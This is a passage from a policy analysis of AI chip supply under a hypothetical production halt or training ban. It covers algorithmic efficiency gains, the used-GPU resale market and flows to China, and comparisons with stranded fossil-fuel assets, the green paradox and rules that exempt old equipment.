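Even if no one makes another chip, existing chips can do more as researchers find better ways to use them. LessWrong's reference entry *Computing Overhang*, which cites a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than before.

Algorithmic progress could have a much larger effect than chip failures. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. A single invention can account for much of this decline. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

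If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could do the work of 243 times as many after five years. That multiple falls to about 230 if 1% of chips fail each year, and to about 150 if 9% do. After a five-year production halt, a cluster of 100,000 H100s that lost 1% of its chips annually could train a model that would have required about 23 million H100s at the start. Failures would cancel the efficiency gains only if two-thirds of working chips broke down every year.

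Progress would probably be slower than that under a halt. Ho and colleagues measured it over years when researchers had more computing power for experiments each year, but under a halt they would have to compete for a fixed stock. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* estimates that software has driven about half of recent AI progress, and lists costly experiments and diminishing returns among the factors that could slow software progress. It also suggests that software progress might become ten times as fast once AI can fully automate AI research.

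Even very slow algorithmic progress would outweigh chip failures. If 9% of chips fail each year, algorithms need to improve by only 10% a year to compensate. A halt in chip production therefore limits what people can do with AI only while algorithms stay much the same, so Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research as well as hardware.

Better algorithms also complicate a ban on training. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that any fixed limit on the size of training runs would soon be out of date, and suggest that experts lower the limit whenever a model reaches an existing level of performance with less computation. If a ban covered only large runs, researchers could keep testing new methods on small models. They might not learn how well those methods worked at large scale until the ban ended, when developers could use them all at once on every chip they had.

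## Used chips and where they go

Most old AI chips stay with their first owner, or at least in the building where they were first installed. A small share reaches new owners through brokers, and some of those chips cross borders. Resale therefore spreads computing power less than one might expect from the number of ageing chips. It matters most to buyers who can't get new chips, especially those in China.

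### What owners do with an old chip

Owners most commonly move a used chip to easier work. In *Used GPUs for AI*, Philpot, the marketing director of a company that serves Bitcoin miners, describes a "value cascade" in which a chip trains large models for about two years, answers users' requests for another two, and then does non-urgent bulk work. The ages are rules of thumb, but the staff of the Jean Zay supercomputer do much the same with their GPUs.

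A chip can also get a new user without moving. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, argues that owners rarely dismantle an installed rack, because powered and cooled halls are scarcer than chips. When one customer leaves, the owner rents the same rack to another. The owner can also sell the whole site with the chips in it.

Chips that do leave usually go to firms that specialise in clearing out data centres. These firms remove the equipment, wipe its storage, test it and sell what works. One of them, Procurri, announced in December 2024 that it had removed the largest installation of Nvidia's own A100 servers outside a hyperscaler. According to Philpot, a refurbished H100, which the dealer has tested and may guarantee, sells for 15 to 25 percentage points more than one sold as is.

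Some buyers want only parts. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* relays a report by the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes that companies in China were taking A100s and H100s out of old systems and rebuilding them into cheap machines for inference. On eBay, the board from an A100 server, with its eight GPUs but nothing else, was listed for about $14,500.

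The rest end up with recyclers or in landfill. Nobody publishes a count of accelerators that owners have destroyed.

### How many chips change hands

The only estimate of the trade's size comes from a hardware dealer. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) puts the resale value of business GPUs displaced by AI upgrades in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion, but gives no method for the estimate.

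The same dealer quotes $2,800 to $4,500 for a used A100, so $4.2 billion would buy 0.9 to 1.5 million of them, equivalent to 280,000 to 450,000 H100s. If the displaced chips were all H100s at $16,000 to $27,000 each, there would be 160,000 to 260,000 of them. Either way, the total is between 0.5% and 1.5% of the 31 million H100-equivalents that designers had sold by mid-2026.

Even that may be too high. Standard Mobile Company says the largest technology companies are clearing out clusters barely two years old. That is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement that it had never retired an A100 server, or with how many H100 leases were renewed in 2026. "Displaced" chips also include any that the owner moved to other work. But large private sales don't appear in public records. The broadest public record, the 10,911 units mentioned earlier, covers sales worth less than 1% of the $4.2 billion.

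Company accounts don't show how much used compute is resold. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) notes that when Amazon reported retiring servers and networking equipment early, it did not say whether this included GPUs or whether anyone bought the equipment. A reasonable guess is that resale moves about 1% of the world's compute stock in a year or two, but the figure could be several times smaller or larger.

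### What keeps chips where they are

Neoclouds often can't sell their chips without their lenders' consent. Cape Fear Advisors read the loan agreements of three of them, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale. Such agreements usually let a borrower sell equipment in the ordinary course of business, but these exclude GPU servers from every provision that allows sales without consent.

The restriction can last for most of a chip's useful life. IREN borrowed $3.6 billion in May 2026 to buy GPUs for a contract with Microsoft, and The Energy Mag's *IREN Secures $3.6B Financing for Microsoft GPU AI Buildout at ~5.9% Cost* (2026) reports that $2.1 billion of this is in notes due on December 31, 2031. In August, CoreWeave (2026) announced a $2.6 billion loan that runs for about five years, although the customer contracts backing it average three. If a customer leaves after three years, CoreWeave has to find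 another for the same chips.

Loans can't be the main reason resale is so small, though, because five hyperscalers own about 71% of the world's AI chips and bought most of them with their own cash. They keep old chips because the chips still earn money.

The design of newer systems makes resale harder too. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks depend on shared cabling and liquid cooling, so a buyer has to take the whole rack and supply it with 120 kilowatts of power. Older eight-GPU servers have a milder version of the problem because their A100s are bare modules that don't fit an ordinary computer. IntuitionLabs quotes a buyer who had seen one for $2,500 because most people "can't do anything with them". A seller was asking $4,500 for the plug-in version of the same chip, though that was a year earlier.

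There is no open market for used TPUs. Google has mostly kept them for itself or rented them out, so few outsiders have the servers, software or experience to run them. The same is true of Amazon's Trainium chips. This keeps a large part of the stock of AI chips off the resale market, since Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, much of it in TPUs.

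Kshirsagar, in a post for Princeton CITP, raises the more general objection that anyone who buys a used H100 also needs power, cooling, networking and people who can run it, and that the companies that have these are largely the ones that would be selling the chips. This holds for big clusters in the United States. It applies less to universities and small firms that want a few servers, and it doesn't apply in a country where companies have data centres but can't get enough new chips to fill them.

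Smaller costs also add up. IntuitionLabs found dealers offering guarantees of 90 days to three years, but the guarantees it checked lapse if the buyer resells the chip. Old servers often need new memory or storage, and Philpot notes that both had become much more expensive by early 2026.

### What used chips cost

Published prices for the same chip can differ by a factor of four.

| Chip | Price each | Kind of price | Source |
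|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | $50–60 | bulk purchase, March 2026 | Cao and colleagues |
| V100, 32 GB | $530–1,200 | asking prices and buyers' reports, 2026 | IntuitionLabs |
| A100, 40 GB | $1,900 | eBay listings, March 2026 | Cao and colleagues |
| A100, 40 GB | $2,000–4,500 | asking prices and buyers' reports, 2025–26 | IntuitionLabs |
| A100, 40 GB | $7,800 | refurbished, early 2026 | Philpot |
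| A100, 80 GB | $5,800 | used, March 2026 | Cao and colleagues |
| A100, 80 GB | $7,000–9,500 | a marketplace's indicative range, autumn 2026 | IntuitionLabs |
| A100, 80 GB | $18,900 | dealer's listing, early 2026 | Philpot |
| H100 | $18,500 | used, March 2026 | Cao and colleagues |
| H100 | $16,000–27,000 | a marketplace's indicative range, autumn 2026 | IntuitionLabs |
| H100, in an eight-GPU server | $19,000–22,500 | used servers, early 2026 | Philpot |

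Hardly any of these figures are confirmed sale prices. IntuitionLabs tried to collect records of completed sales from eBay, but the site blocked the attempt, so it relied on forum posts. Most of the other figures come from companies with something to sell. A dealer can list an A100 at $18,900 for months without finding a buyer.

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Cambridge, give prices for two versions of the A100. Their price chart shows $1,900 for the version with 40 gigabytes of memory, and their cost comparison uses $5,800 for the one with 80.

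They also fitted a curve to used prices:

*P*(*t*) = *P*₀ · exp(−(*t*/τ)^β)

*P*₀ is the launch price and *t* is the chip's age in months. If β is above 1, the price falls faster as the chip gets older. For the A100, which launched at $12,000, the fitted β is 4.66 and τ is 61.7 months. The curve fits the data almost perfectly, but it is no good for forecasting. It gives about $1,000 for August 2026 and $280 for March 2027, but a buyer quoted by IntuitionLabs was still seeing A100s on eBay for $2,000 to $4,000 in August 2026.

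### A year with 128 second-hand V100s

Cao and colleagues tested whether chips that data centres throw out can still do useful work. In 2024 they bought 128 used V100s at around $200 each and put them in 16 servers, along with used processors, memory, motherboards and network cards. The cluster cost about $32,000, roughly the price of one new H100 at the time. By March 2026 the same parts would have cost $22,000. They ran the cluster for a year as a working inference service.

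Their main test used Llama 70B, whose 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A V100 of this type holds 16 gigabytes. Standard software would split every layer of the model across several GPUs, which then have to exchange partial results at each layer. V100s have slow links, so the team wrote software that gives each GPU one of the model's 80 layers. Each GPU computes its layer and passes the result to the next. This needs only about 3 gigabytes a second between GPUs, a hundredth of what the links inside a server can carry. The servers' ordinary processors move the data while the GPUs keep calculating.

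The table compares the cluster with a new system of eight B200s, which cost $600,000. The last two columns are worked out from the team's carbon, speed and price figures. The break-even price is the electricity price at which the two systems cost the same per token over three years:

break-even price = (B200 purchase cost − V100 purchase cost) / (V100 energy − B200 energy)

with everything measured per million tokens.

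| Work on the 70B model | 128 V100s, tokens per second | Eight B200s, tokens per second | V100 energy per million tokens | Break-even price per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompts, short answers | 1,512 | 37,045 | 1.7 kWh | 1 cent |
| Short prompts, long answers | 2,536 | 24,695 | 1.0 kWh | 18 cents |
| Sampled chatbot conversations | 3,520 | 41,857 | 0.7 kWh | 12 cents |

For long answers, the purchase cost spread over three years is 9 cents per million tokens for the V100s and 26 cents for the B200s, but the V100s use 1.0 kilowatt-hour per million tokens while the B200s use 0.06. The V100s are therefore cheaper overall wherever electricity costs less than 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. With five years of use, this break-even price drops to about 10 cents, because the B200s' high purchase price is spread over more tokens.

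These break-even prices are probably too high, because the team's figures imply that each V100 draws only about 60 watts, before cooling, whatever the workload. Nvidia rates the chip at 300 watts. The same calculation gives about 580 watts for a B200, which is well over half its rating. GPUs in a long assembly line do spend time waiting, but 60 watts is close to what a V100 draws when idle, and it leaves no power for the 16 servers that hold them. If each V100 drew 150 watts, the break-even price for long answers would be about 7 cents. At the full 300 watts, it would be about 3 cents. The team used industrial electricity prices of 12 cents for the United States and 5.6 cents for China, so at 150 watts the cluster would be worth running in China but not in the United States.

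The cost comparison also overstates the cluster's advantage because it counts only the $7,680 spent on the V100s, while the B200 price covers a complete system. On that basis, the V100s deliver 3.2 times as many tokens per second per dollar of hardware when prompts are long. Counting the cluster's full $22,000 cost reduces that ratio to 1.1. Neither figure includes the work of writing the software.

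The cluster's results look much better on a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. With long prompts it produced 224,000 tokens a second, against 63,000 for a single B200. But this is 148 times its speed on the 70B model, which has only about nine times as many parameters. The B200s were 14 times faster per chip on the smaller model. With long answers, the cluster was slower than one B200 even on the smaller model, so a buyer should be wary of planning around the best result.

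Used A100s may be the better bargain. Cao and colleagues estimate that, over three years at American electricity prices, generating long answers with the 70B model costs 11 cents per million tokens on used A100s, 15 cents on V100s and 26 cents on new B200s. The A100s ran an older version of the standard software than the B200s, so updating it could probably lower their cost further.

The cluster was more reliable than its age would suggest. Over the year it had 58 incidents, and restarting something fixed 50 of them. The team replaced five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. They report a failure rate of 6.25% a year, counting every broken part. For GPUs alone the rate is 0.8%, about the same as for the new H100s in Delta. The team had tested the chips beforehand and thrown out the bad ones, so a buyer of an untested batch would see more failures.

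### Why old chips cross borders

An old chip is worth most to someone with cheap electricity or no access to new chips. Both conditions apply in China. According to Semafor, Nvidia's chief executive has argued that Chinese companies have so much clean energy that they can make up for less efficient chips by using more of them. Nvidia wants to sell to China and benefits if people think export controls are futile, but the argument is correct, though incomplete.

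The scarcity of new chips has raised what Chinese buyers will pay for used ones much more than cheap power has. An A100 draws about 0.8 kilowatts. At the electricity prices Cao and colleagues used, running one in China instead of the United States saves about $450 a year.

The best evidence comes from the Financial Times, which interviewed Chinese chip traders in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that the newspaper found the price of an A100 server rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June. The article converts 600,000 yuan to both $82,000 and $67,000, but the higher figure fits the exchange rate it uses for other servers. If a server holds eight A100s, $82,000 works out to about $10,000 for each six-year-old chip, two to five times what Cao and colleagues found in March.

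The United States and China had cut off supply at the same time. The United States prosecuted people it accused of smuggling, and Taiwan and Malaysia opened their own investigations. Meanwhile, Chinese customs officers stopped shipments of the H200, which Washington had approved for export. Huawei couldn't make enough chips to fill the gap. Prices of newer Nvidia servers rose too. *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026), a Reuters report based on four people in the industry, gives a price of about 7 million yuan for a B300 server in April. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*, a summary of the Financial Times story, gives a later figure of more than 8 million yuan, double the price six months before.

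GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, also citing the Financial Times, reported in 2024 that eight A100s rented for about $6 an hour in China and $10 in the United States. Restricted chips were evidently plentiful in China then. By mid-2026, rental prices in China had matched or passed those in the United States.

The tripled price is a sign that old chips were hard to bring into China, because easy entry would have kept the price closer to the American one. Many of the A100s on sale were probably already in the country and passing from one Chinese owner to another. Such sales don't change the total number of chips in China, but they keep in use some that might otherwise have been scrapped.

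V100s, by contrast, are leaving China. According to IntuitionLabs, a buyer on an American forum could get a 32-gigabyte V100 from Chinese suppliers in August 2026 for about $530, including shipping and duty. Chinese companies evidently have more V100s than they want, even while they compete for A100s.

Used cars are a well-documented comparison. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement, Mexico opened its border in 2005 to American cars that were 10 to 15 years old. *International Trade in Used Vehicles* (Lucas Davis and Matthew Kahn, 2010) found that more than 2.5 million crossed within a few years. These cars polluted more than the average American car but less than the average Mexican one, so the average car became cleaner in both countries. But total greenhouse gas emissions rose, mainly because Mexican owners kept driving cars that Americans would have scrapped.

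Trade in old chips should work similarly. If an American company sells its A100s to a buyer who has only V100s, the average chip becomes more efficient in both places, and the world has more working chips than if the seller had scrapped them. But this trade is likely to stay much smaller than the trade in used cars, because chips need more supporting infrastructure than cars do, and because the United States has been tightening its restrictions on chips, whereas Mexico had lifted its restrictions on used cars.

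*US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports, from CNBC's interviews with people in the trade, that sellers offered thousands of B300s after the American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad. The sellers had meant these chips for data centres with Chinese customers. The chips were new or nearly new, and obsolescence had nothing to do with the sales. Computing power can also cross a border while the chips stay where they are. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) describes Asian data centres trying to rent their spare capacity to Americans, which is much quicker than shipping servers across the Pacific and would not appear in customs records.

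### What a pool of old chips can do

Someone who collected enough old chips could in theory train a large model on them. Matching the 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3 would take about 52,000 A100s or 130,000 V100s, based on the chips' ratings for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

At the used prices Cao and colleagues give, 52,000 A100s would cost about $300 million, the same as 16,384 used H100s, but would need nearly twice the power, so only a buyer who couldn't get H100s would choose them.

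The V100s would cost only about $22 million with their servers, but it would be very hard to keep them working together. A V100's links are only a third as fast as an H100's. If 130,000 V100s had incidents at the same rate as the Cambridge cluster, there would be one every nine minutes, compared with about one every three hours for Llama 3's developers. Meta's engineers have since designed software for jobs with a failure every 18 minutes, so this is not impossible, but a group with the skill to do it could probably find better chips. The largest training runs have also grown a great deal since Llama 3 in 2024.

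Old chips bought in small lots are much more useful for inference than for training, because inference doesn't need them all to work together. The Cambridge cluster shows that even 16-gigabyte V100s can run a 70-billion-parameter model. The leading models of 2026 are much larger, and fewer owners of old chips could run them. A trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would need at least 63 of these V100s just to store its parameters.

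A small share of the world's chips can make a large difference to one buyer. One per cent of the computing power that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025 equals about 200,000 H100s. That would have increased the computing power Chinese companies owned at the time, excluding smuggled chips, by about a fifth. But supplying that much with A100s would take about 670,000 of them, which would be hard to move, house and power without anyone noticing.

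Philpot expects the chips that companies are installing now to reach the used market between 2028 and 2030. There will be far more of them than there were A100s. But many are in liquid-cooled racks that few buyers could run, or are collateral for loans that last until 2031, and a growing number are TPUs. Their owners may find it easier to rent them out in place than to sell them.

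## Stranded fossil-fuel plant and rules that spare old equipment

Owners rarely scrap an old chip that still earns money, so a government that wanted it out of service would have to ban its use or pay the owner to stop. Governments have much more experience doing this with coal plants and old cars, which are also expensive to buy and fairly cheap to keep running. Researchers have measured how much future use such equipment locks in and who loses money when it is retired early. They have also studied how owners respond when they expect a rule or are exempt from one.

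### Committed use

In 2010 Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews worked out how much CO₂ the world would emit if nobody built another power plant, boiler or car that burned fossil fuel. They multiplied the yearly emissions of existing equipment by its remaining years of use and added up the results. The total, which they called committed emissions, was about 500 billion tonnes.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, repeated the calculation for equipment in use in 2018. They assumed that power plants and industrial boilers last 40 years and cars 15, and that owners run them as much as in the past. Existing equipment would emit 658 billion tonnes of CO2, and power plants that companies were planning or building would add 188 billion. The world could emit only another 420 to 580 billion tonnes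 for an even or better chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C.

These totals depend heavily on how long owners keep their equipment. Keeping it five years more or less changes the figure for existing plant by 70 to 100 billion tonnes. Smith, Forster and colleagues (2019), in *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5°C warming*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, but it relies on an orderly phase-out and deep cuts in other greenhouse gases.

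The same sum works for chips. If sales have long grown by a factor of *g* a year and owners keep every chip for *L* years, the future use built into a compute stock is

*S* × [*L* − (1 − *g*⁻ᴸ) / ln *g*]

where *S* is all the computing power ever sold. The result is in H100-years, each of which is the work of one H100 running for a year. The table uses the 31 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026 and the recent growth factor of 2.5.

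| Life of every chip | Committed use, million H100-years |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 61 |
| 4 years | 91 |
| 6 years | 152 |
| 8 years | 214 |

If chips last six years, the total equals about 63,000 times the 54 days of Llama 3 training that Meta logged. Doubling chip life from three years to six adds only 6% to the stock but multiplies its committed use by 2.5, because most of the chips are nearly new. With six-year lives, the average chip would have 82% of its life left. China's coal plants, which averaged 11 years old in 2018, had less than three-quarters of their assumed 40-year lives left.

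Committed use hardly matters for the world as a whole while sales keep growing. The chips sold by mid-2026 would do less than 2% of the computing of the following six years if sales kept growing at the recent rate, and about 31% if yearly sales stopped growing. The calculation is more useful for a country that can't buy new chips. Chinese companies owned roughly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled ones. If those chips have six-year lives and the same mix of ages as the world's stock, they would provide about 5 million H100-years even if no more arrived. Export controls have probably made China's chips older than average, which would lower the figure.

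How much of the time owners run their equipment also matters. Tong and colleagues found that running power plants and factories for nine percentage points more of the time had about the same effect as keeping them five years longer. Raising chip utilization from 50%, as on the Delta supercomputer, to 90%, as on Jean Zay, would increase committed use by 80%, while keeping every chip for nine years instead of six would increase it by 61%. An owner cut off from new chips can therefore gain more by filling idle hours than by keeping its chips for three more years.

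An important limit of the comparison with emissions is that computing power doesn't accumulate. CO₂ released in 2026 will still be warming the planet in 2050, so it makes sense to set a budget for the total, but an hour of computing power that nobody uses is lost. The models that people train with it do last, however. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that once a dangerous model exists, governments may be unable to verify that every copy has been deleted, and a few GPUs may be enough to run one. Committed use therefore matters most before anyone has trained such a model.

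### Who loses when equipment closes early

An asset is stranded when it loses its value earlier than its owner planned. Climate policy could strand much of the world's fossil fuel. McGlade and Ekins (2015), in *The geographical distribution of fossil fuels unused when limiting global warming*, used an economic model of the size, location and type of the world's reserves. To have at least an even chance of staying below 2°C, the world could emit about 1,100 billion tonnes of CO₂ between 2011 and 2050, but burning all the reserves would release about three times as much. In the model, a third of the oil, half of the gas and over 80% of the coal stayed unused until 2050. According to Carbon Brief's *Meeting two degree climate target means 80 per cent of world's coal*, capturing CO₂ from power plants changed this only modestly, because the technology was expensive and companies could build it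 only so fast.

Coal left in the ground can still be mined if the policy changes, but chips lose value while they sit idle, so even a temporary ban on using them would cause large permanent losses.

The size of the loss depends on what the ban covers. The 31 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026 would be worth about $570 billion at $18,500 each, the price of a used H100 in March 2026. That is probably too high, since Google and Amazon pay less for chips they design themselves. A ban on only the largest training runs would destroy just part of this value, because owners could still use the chips for inference. Under the agreement Barnett describes, people could keep running existing models in monitored data centres. But if countries didn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off and let inspectors check that the chips stayed off. The loss would then depend largely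 on whether inspectors could tell training from inference.

The people who bear such losses may live far from the equipment. *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues, 2022) estimates the profits of 43,439 oil and gas production sites in two scenarios, one in which investors expect current policies to continue and one in which the European Union and East Asia carry out their plans to reach net zero. Profits over 15 years, discounted at 6% a year, differ by $1.4 trillion between the two. The paper then traces the ownership of each site through a network of 1.8 million companies.

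Sites in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accounted for 39% of the losses, but owners in those countries bore about 55%. Governments bore about a third of the losses worldwide, and private individuals more than half, partly through pension funds. At 239 companies, the losses exceeded shareholders' equity, which would leave those companies technically insolvent. Workers and suppliers would lose too, since the fall in revenue was about four times the fall in profit.

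With chips, the first losses would fall mainly on the shareholders of the hyperscalers, which own most of the chips. Neoclouds own far fewer but have borrowed far more heavily, so many of their losses would pass to lenders. Semieniuk and colleagues tracked shares but not loans, so their method would miss much of the damage from neoclouds, as well as guarantees such as Meta's at Hyperion.

Tong and colleagues calculated that staying within the 1.5°C carbon budget would require power plants and factories to close before they were 25 years old, or to run much less. Coal plants have mostly closed later than that. American coal units that closed in 2018 had averaged 46 years in service, down from 56 for those that closed in 2015, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Governments also delay closures when power is short. In May 2025 the US Department of Energy ordered the J.H. Campbell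 coal plant in Michigan to stay open, about a week before its planned closure. An order to switch off chips would face similar pressure while chip rents were high.

### Buying before a rule takes effect

Owners and buyers may respond to a rule before it exists. In 2008 the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that plans to cut fossil-fuel use could increase it in the short run, an effect he called the green paradox. If an oil company expects a law to limit sales from 2050, the oil it was keeping in the ground until then becomes less valuable, so it sells more now. Prices fall, and people burn more oil.

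Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, give a simple version in which oil costs nothing to extract. If *S*₀ is the initial amount of oil, δ the interest rate and η the response of demand to price, sales in year *t* are

*q*(*t*) = δη*S*₀e^(−δη*t*)

With δ at 3% and η at 0.59, companies sell about 1.8% of the remaining oil each year. If a law caps sales from 2050 at 17% of their starting level, then by this formula it blocks sales between 2050 and 2110 equal to about 14% of all the oil, which gives owners a reason to sell that oil sooner. The example leaves out new discoveries and growing demand, so it illustrates the mechanism and does not forecast oil use.

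To test the idea, Norman and Schlenker used a prediction market on the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions. On days in 2009 and 2010 when traders thought the bill more likely to pass, oil prices tended to fall, including prices for delivery two years later. The researchers estimate that passing the bill would have raised current world oil use by 2%. The biggest changes in the odds came from committee meetings scheduled in advance, so falling oil prices are unlikely to have caused them.

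Other studies find the same behaviour on a modest scale. Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, used coal prices from when the Senate's climate effort collapsed in 2010 to estimate that the expected law might have added over 12 million tonnes of CO₂ before the effort collapsed, or about three hours of the world's emissions. Norman and Schlenker point out that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill happened in the same period, which makes the effect hard to isolate. Albuquerque, Kruttli and colleagues (2024), in *Financing and the Green Paradox*, find that polluting firms invested more when they expected regulation to make borrowing more expensive later.

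Congress passed the US acid rain programme in 1990, and it took effect in 1995. Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf found in 2014 that coal prices fell between those years, as the green paradox predicts, but found no evidence that power plants burned more high-sulphur coal. The green paradox therefore seems real but usually small, and a law can still cut total emissions if the later reductions exceed the early increase.

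Trucks are a better comparison for chips than oil is, because buyers can stock up on equipment that will last for years. In 2007 the United States introduced stricter limits on pollution from new diesel engines. Sales of the heaviest trucks fell from about 284,000 in 2006 to about 151,000 in 2007. Weaker demand for freight explains part of the drop, but Katherine Rittenhouse and Matthew Zaragoza-Watkins (2018) found a clear surge in sales before the limits and a slump afterwards, because buyers had bought early to avoid the new engines.

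Chinese companies did much the same with Nvidia's H20. Nikkei Asia reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia to deliver about a million of them, roughly a year's supply, by the end of May 2025. When the United States began requiring licences in April, Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth of an order worth more than $12 billion. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* gives a higher total for first-quarter orders from Chinese companies including these three.

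Sources quoted by Fortune (2025) said the boom in orders came mainly from demand for a very popular model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had just released. Demand and fear of a ban probably both contributed. The three companies had begun preparing for a ban the year before, but they also had immediate work for the chips, so buying early carried little risk. The amount of computing power was also modest. Nikkei Asia estimated that an H20 has a tenth of an H100's power for training, so a million H20s would equal about 100,000 H100s.

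Stockpiles of chipmaking equipment may matter more, because the machines can produce new chips for many years. Mobile World Live reported that China's imports of such equipment rose 44% in the first seven months of 2024, to $25.9 billion, ahead of wider US restrictions. That figure exaggerates the surge because imports were weak in the same months of 2023; the total was only 20% higher than in those months of 2022. But imports had already risen year on year in October 2023, from $2.4 billion to $4.3 billion, according to Cao's *China sees surge in value of semiconductor-manufacturing equipment orders*. IFP, an American think tank, writes that Huawei also stockpiled unfinished chips and high-bandwidth memory before controls took effect.

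Rented computing power is harder to stockpile than purchased chips. On 12 November 2026, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia chips in overseas data centres because they expected Washington to restrict remote access. The US government issued its rule four days later, and it took effect on 19 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). A company could have kept using chips it had bought, but it can't use reserved chips if the provider can't get a licence to supply them. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reported that by December Tencent was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia hardware and rentals to Chinese suppliers.

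The largest known store of unused chips results instead from Chinese import limits. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. The United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing was holding back large imports to limit dependence on American technology. At late-November US rental rates, the chips could have rented for about $94 million a day. Their computing power equals more than half of what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, so Beijing could raise China's capacity sharply by letting them in. Meanwhile, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that US rules allow, for over $35 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*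 (2026).

Barnett warns that a government expecting a worldwide ban on advanced AI could also stockpile chips in advance and hide them. This would make the ban harder to enforce, because officials can track new chips from a few factories much more easily than they can find chips already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Epoch AI could identify which company owned only 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Satellites can find a large working data centre by its cooling equipment, but they can't find chips stored in boxes this way because those chips need no cooling.

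Advance notice of a new rule can therefore give buyers time to stockpile the hardware it will restrict. The H20 orders amounted to a year's supply, and Nvidia delivered only part of them because the licence requirement came before the rest could ship. If the requirement had come a few months later, the buyers might have received them all.

### Rules that apply only to new equipment

Governments often set stricter standards for new equipment and leave existing equipment alone. Howard Gruenspecht, an American economist, showed in 1982 how this can backfire with cars. Suppose an old car needs an $1,800 repair, after which it would be worth $2,000. Its owner would gain $200 by repairing it, so would rather sell it to a scrapyard for $300. If a pollution standard raises the price of new cars, some buyers turn to used ones, and the repaired car might be worth $2,200. The owner would then gain $400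 by repairing it, so the car stays on the road. In Gruenspecht's simulations, stricter standards for new cars could raise total emissions for several years, because old cars polluted much more than new ones.

American power plants are the best-known case of rules that spare old equipment. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set federal limits for new plants and left most existing ones under looser state rules. From 1977, an old plant also had to meet the new standards if its owner made a major modification, which gave owners a reason to avoid improving their plants. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue studied 44 electricity companies and found in 1993 that the rules had raised the average age of their equipment by about three years, but they found no significant increase in emissions.

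In a 2006 review of rules that spare old equipment, the Harvard economist Robert Stavins concluded that they slow its replacement, cost more than rules that treat all equipment alike, and can even increase pollution. Legislators still favour them, partly because fitting pollution controls to old equipment is expensive and its owners lobby hard against having to do it.

If only new AI chips had to carry control mechanisms, owners would replace old chips almost as quickly as before, unless the mechanisms made customers unwilling to rent the new ones. Under the rule for a full data centre, the B200's costs in late November 2026 would have had to rise by about $3.80 an hour before an owner did better to keep an H100, because the B200 earned so much more per kilowatt. Buying the B200 cost $1.51 an hour, so a mechanism that added 5% to its price would have cost less than eight cents an hour. In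 September the B200's costs would have had to rise by only about 55 cents an hour, but that was still seven times the cost of the mechanism.

The Gruenspecht effect is weak for chips because they improve quickly. A new car does much the same job as an old one, so a modest rise in the price of new cars can persuade owners to keep the cars they have. But a new chip may do several times as much work with the same electricity. Most owners would replace their chips anyway, and exempt chips would soon be a small share of the stock, though their number would fall slowly.

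The effect could be strong among buyers who want to avoid the controls or can't legally buy the new chips. For them, an exempt chip is worth more than its speed alone would justify. In China, for example, A100 servers tripled in price in about six months when newer chips became hard to get. A rule that covered only new chips could therefore move exempt ones from owners who don't mind monitoring to the buyers regulators worry about most. If a rule treated upgraded old servers as new, owners might also put off adding faster network cards or memory, just as utilities put off improving their plants.

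Congress eventually dealt with old power plants by regulating total pollution. The acid rain programme limited sulphur dioxide from the biggest old plants as well as new ones, and let companies trade permits. Governments could similarly regulate data centres instead of individual chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list cameras and measurements of power and network traffic as ways to check what a data centre is doing. These might work for older chips without built-in security, though nobody knows whether they would cover every case.

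### Paying owners to close early

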